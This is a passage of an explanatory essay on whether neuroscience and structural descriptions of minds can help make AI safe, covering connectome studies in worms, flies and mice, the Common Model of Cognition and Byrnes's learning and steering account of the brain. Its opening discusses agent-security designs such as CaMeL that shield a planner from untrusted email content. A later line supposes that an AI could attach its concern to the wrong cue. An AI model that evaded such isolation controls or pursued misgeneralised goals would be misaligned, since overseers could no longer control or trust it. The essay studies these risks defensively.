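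Software also cannot track labels inside each network. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software therefore has to assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. If a model reads a private contract and a public web page and then answers a question about the page, the software must treat the answer as private. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing these strict labels with estimates of how much information about each input the output contains. Precise estimates might require researchers to look inside the model, which the software structure was supposed to make unnecessary.

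Still, CaMeL can be used with different models without decoding them, which is one of the properties Mayer wants from a structural description. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same protocol with five models from three companies. The protocol works with all five because people designed the connections between the system's parts, so this doesn't support Mayer's bet that the models share an internal structure.

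The separation restricts the planner's reasoning only by limiting the information it receives. The privileged model can't take the contents of Bob's email into account, because it never receives them. It can still use everything it learned in training, including anything about manipulating people.

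## Evidence from research on brains

If all general intelligences share a structure, as Mayer bets, the human brain has that structure, and neuroscientists may be able to find it there. Some of them map every neuron and connection in a small nervous system. Others propose a few large parts and check whether measurements of the brain fit the proposal. It is hard to judge either approach by its results because nobody knows the correct account of how a brain works. Two researchers therefore tried the field's usual methods on a machine that people had designed.

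### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run old games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for three behaviours of an animal.

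Engineers already know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction controls what other parts do with the numbers in a few small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the sums. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to this description.

They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which one game happens to need at that point and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it.

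Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as a visual neuron responds to a certain stimulus, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. Those signals are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

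The wiring was more informative. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) had already grouped the transistors in one region by their positions and connections. One group held data, and another controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. A computer architect would recognise both groups. Jonas and Kording still thought that finding such groups left them far from understanding the processor.

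They had complete data and could run any experiment, as interpretability researchers can with an artificial network. But their experiment was harder than necessary because starting a game involves many functions at once. They say the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study a language model's circuit for closing quotation marks have isolated a single function in this way.

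Jonas and Kording also thought that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it, which favours the structural approach. But they pointed out that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. People may eventually guess the right one if the brain is simple, but they may never do so if it isn't.

### What counts as having understood a circuit

The study prompted several replies. *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017) discussed it and asked whether examining the hardware is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agreed that neuroscientists should test their tools on a system they can observe completely, but preferred artificial networks, which roughly resemble brains and can learn complex tasks.

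Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tried to define the understanding that was missing. On their definition, people have reverse-engineered a circuit only if they can name a minimal set of changes that would make it behave in another way they want. They must do this with limited memory, so they can't store the whole circuit and try everything. A perfect simulation of the chip doesn't meet this standard.

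Gurushankar and Grover then proved that, under certain assumptions, no computer program can solve this problem for every circuit and every desired behaviour. They relied on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether what a program computes has a given non-trivial property. People can still understand particular circuits, and the two researchers worked through several small ones, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

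### Three hundred neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published the first map of their connections, or connectome, in 1986, after 15 years of work. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that acts on the next. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms. If a connectome were enough to explain a nervous system, researchers should have been able to explain this one long ago.

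*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far researchers have come in simulating a worm. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling but not learning or the worm's ability to follow a smell. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some of its responses to what it senses. In both cases, researchers had to fill gaps in the data because nobody has measured the electrical properties that determine how most of the worm's neurons respond.

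The most direct test of the wiring came in 2023, when Francesco Randi and colleagues used optogenetics, which activates genetically modified neurons with light, to record how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often spread differently than one would predict from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this.

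Quilee Simeon and colleagues predicted the worm's neural activity without a wiring diagram by training artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The networks don't model the worm's senses or behaviour, and there is no obvious way to use them to predict the effect of removing a particular neuron.

### Predicting what a fly will do

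Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, using a connectome with 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to by

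Δv = ± W × n,

where n is the number of synapses between the two. The sign depends on whether the first neuron's chemical excites or inhibits, which software had predicted for each neuron. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the model's only free parameter. Every neuron stays silent until the researchers activate some of them.

In simulations, the researchers activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether this made MN9 fire, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, or proboscis. With the real connection weights, MN9 fired in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the weights at random, it fired in one simulation out of 100, so the prediction that MN9 fires depends on the actual wiring.

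For a broader test, they activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, both in the model and in living flies. The table compares the model's predictions with what the flies did.

| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis didn't extend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them. But the model also identified 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with only one false alarm, while predicting "no movement" every time would have identified none.

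The model's errors were also informative. A cell type called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which in turn inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom works by lifting this second inhibition. In the model, the middle neuron is already silent, so there is no inhibition to lift. They suspected that another type, Usnea, works partly through neuropeptides, slower-acting signalling molecules that the model omits. When they disrupted neuropeptide production in those cells alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

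This model describes the wiring in detail and everything else crudely. It represents neurons as simple switches with a leak and leaves out the body, yet it still predicts which cells will produce a movement. Marr would not have been surprised that much of the implementation could be left out. However, nobody could have known in advance which details were unnecessary, and the two failures suggest that some of the omitted details matter.

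Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built networks whose connections follow the fly's own. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the connections alone to predict that six cell types help the fly to see shapes, which experiments could test. Researchers are also producing more wiring maps, including a complete one of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has now appeared in the journal *Cell* and is described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

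*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* addresses more directly whether parts of a nervous system could be changed separately. It calculates from the wiring that small groups of neurons operate almost independently, so stimulating one group should have little effect outside it. Other analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons, which would suggest the opposite. Only experiments that stimulate the groups can show which is right. If the groups are real, they would be good places to intervene, though finding them required a map of the whole brain.

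### The uploaded fly and the digital sphinx

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed a video of a virtual fly supposedly controlled by a simulated brain. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said its emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons, and contrasted its approach with earlier projects that relied on reinforcement learning instead of brain data.

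The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead reports that Eon combined a published connectome, a published model of the fly's body and part of a model of its visual system, and used deep reinforcement learning to join them. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network connected to the body in this way might walk just as well. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could have controlled the legs at all, since the system seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

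In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team made the same point with an experiment. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random and left the worm's wiring as it was. They then trained a separate network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the combined system walked like a fly.

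The trained network had produced the result, just as a complex alignment map can make almost any algorithm appear to fit a network. Shiu's 2024 study guarded against this by shuffling the connections, and it compared the model's predictions with data from living flies that had not been used to build the model. Eon has published no comparable test of its walking fly.

Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which he co-wrote, distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded to the announcement by calling for agreed definitions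 and tests.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the fly model has, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand.

The fly map covers a route from taste to movement, so researchers could activate one end and watch the other. The mouse sample is 0.2% of a brain, and many of its connections lead to unmapped cells outside it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the mouse brain as proofs of concept. Very few datasets record both the activity and the wiring of the same animal, and inferring what neurons do from their wiring remains unsolved.

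The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Teams are now aiming for ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole. In a human sample of about one cubic millimetre, people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. The narrow AI that Mayer suggests could upload a human would therefore have to do something far beyond what researchers can do for a mouse.

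### Five parts of a human-like mind

Researchers who start from structure don't need any of these maps. In 2017 John Laird, who had helped to create the Soar architecture, and two colleagues proposed what is now the Common Model of Cognition. It is meant to capture what researchers agree on about the organisation of a human-like mind, and it is the nearest thing in cognitive science to the shared design that Mayer is betting on. Each of its five parts has a rough counterpart in the brain:

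- long-term memory, in the hippocampus and the nearby temporal lobe
- working memory, in the prefrontal cortex
- procedural memory, which stores how to do things, in the basal ganglia
- perception, in the sensory areas of the cortex
- action, in the motor cortex

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested this design on brain scans with a method called dynamic causal modelling. In its simplest form, the method assumes that activity changes according to

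dx/dt = Ax + Cu,

where x is the activity of each region, u marks events in the task, C says which regions those events affect, and A contains the strength of each region's influence on the others. A theory of the mind's structure determines which entries of A have to be zero. If perception has no direct link to long-term memory, for example, the entry for that link is zero. Software estimates the other entries, predicts the scanner's signal from them, and scores the theory by how well it fits, with a penalty for complexity.

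The researchers compared the Common Model with six alternatives, three that arranged the regions in a hierarchy and three that connected them through a single hub. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* cites a study of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, in which the Common Model again fitted better than any alternative. *The Structured Mind at Rest* extended the method to people lying in the scanner with no task. It used simulated task events and took the locations of the five regions from many earlier studies instead of choosing them separately for each task.

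These are real tests, because the Common Model could have done worse than its rivals. But it was compared only with the rivals the researchers thought to include, and they chose the five regions beforehand, so the analysis couldn't have revealed a sixth part. The analysis also uses averages over very large numbers of neurons, and averages over regions of the microprocessor led to a mixture of true and false conclusions. A definite hypothesis about the structure should help, but establishing that the prefrontal cortex stores what working memory stores in the model would take a test of causal abstraction, not just a good fit to a pattern of influence.

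The Parkinson's study uses the Common Model as a template and finds that the basal ganglia modulate other connections more strongly in people with the disease. This finding could help doctors decide where to look, but it isn't a treatment.

Mayer faces a further difficulty because none of the five parts is a planner or a world model. If people plan by repeatedly passing information between memory, perception and action, nobody can limit their planning by limiting one part. The best-supported structural description of the human mind may therefore divide it in a way that doesn't help with the constraint he wants.

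### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Mayer on search depth, has his own structural account of the brain. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, makes the case for Byrnes's account in the magazine Asterisk.

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. It can do little at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes. It controls innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem the signals that train it, such as rewards for food, warmth, play and company. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other mostly because their steering subsystems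 reward different things, while their cortexes work in much the same way.

This division implies that researchers need different kinds of knowledge about the two subsystems. What a cortex has learned differs from person to person, but if a general learning algorithm produced it, researchers can describe the algorithm without decoding what it learned. AI developers already have powerful learning algorithms. Evolution built up the steering subsystem as a long list of particular rules, and nobody can work out from general principles which of them makes people feel shame or want to help a friend. To give an AI similar motives, researchers would have to find and decode the relevant circuits.

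Genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent a friend, so Byrnes has to explain how fixed circuits can reward anything as abstract as a friend's good opinion. He proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or fleeing, from activity in the learning subsystem.

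An invented example shows how this could work without labels. Suppose an animal flinches by instinct when something bites it. An assessor predicts the flinch from two learned units. Unit 4712 happens to be active when a certain dog is near, and unit 88 is active in the evening. The prediction p is the sum of the weights of the active units. After each event, the weight of every active unit changes by half of s − p, where s is 1 if the animal flinched and 0 if it didn't.

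Both weights start at zero. When the dog bites one evening, both rise to 0.5. An evening without the dog lowers the weight of unit 88 to 0.25, and a bite in the daytime raises the weight of unit 4712 to 0.75. With more experience, the weight of unit 88 approaches 0 and that of unit 4712 approaches 1. The steering subsystem can then react to the sight of the dog without anyone having to find out what unit 4712 stands for.

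This may be a partial answer to the problem of unlabelled entities, which Byrnes raised against Mayer. It is only partial because the assessor can't distinguish things that it has always experienced together. If the dog bites every evening and never appears in the daytime, both weights stay at 0.5, and the assessor will predict half a flinch on a peaceful evening years later. An AI that learned to care about people in this way might attach its concern to something that merely accompanied people during training.

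### How well the evidence supports the division

Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. The finding is weak support by itself, because these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for those jobs.

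Experiments on particular circuits are stronger evidence. Researchers have found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that drive animals to seek company after isolation, and others that help control mating. In songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the song the bird is trying to copy, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings support the idea that the brain uses many specialised teaching signals, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist in the form Byrnes describes. Marblestone says the theory is "far from validated in its details".

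Neuroscientists can object to the division between learning and steering regions. Areas of the cortex differ from birth in their connections and cell types, and the steering regions can change with experience. Marblestone grants both points but considers them differences of degree. In 2020, Joseph Cesario and colleagues criticised the related popular idea that evolution placed a rational brain on top of an older, instinctive one. Other vertebrates have versions of the same basic regions. Byrnes can accept this criticism because his division depends on which regions learn from scratch, not on which evolved first.

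The practical objection is more serious, because a connectome may reveal the least about the part of the brain that most needs decoding. Byrnes's account requires researchers to decode the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, which a wiring diagram leaves out. These signals contributed to the mismatch in the worm and probably to the Usnea error in the fly. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take several large brain-mapping projects.

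The theory also matters for AI only if future systems resemble the brain closely enough. Byrnes expects developers to arrive at a continually learning system with a world model and an innate source of rewards. If large language models prove sufficient, Marblestone accepts that this account of the brain is of little help in making them safe.

### What has reached AI systems

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) lists the main ways neuroscience might help. Developers could copy the brain's representations, information processing or architecture. They could also build robust senses and movement by imitating brain data and bodies, train AI further on brain recordings, borrow neuroscientists' methods for interpretability, or scale up architectures based on theories of cognition.

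Detailed knowledge of the brain has already changed some artificial networks. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of ordinary image classifiers. This made the classifiers more robust to images distorted to fool them, but it did not limit what they could reason about. Attempts to copy whole brains and bodies have so far produced models of worms and flies, and the digital sphinx is a warning about how to judge them.

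AI researchers have also used structural ideas from neuroscience, mostly to make AI more capable. Marblestone gives the example of DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games, which learned partly by replaying past experience, as the hippocampus seems to do.

For safety, the clearest tested case is the reflection training that Anthropic's researchers based on global workspace theory. It made a language model more honest by changing which concepts the model used, without changing how its reasoning was organised.

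The Common Model has not yet led to a comparable intervention, and Byrnes's account remains a proposal. If someone built an AI with a steering subsystem, changing its reward circuits would be an architecture-level intervention, but it would act on the system's goals, whereas Mayer wants to intervene on its reasoning. Developers could try a small version without a map of the hypothalamus. They could give an agent in a simple game a few fixed reward circuits and a set of assessors, let it learn, and check whether its motives carry over to situations where cues that occurred together during learning no longer do.
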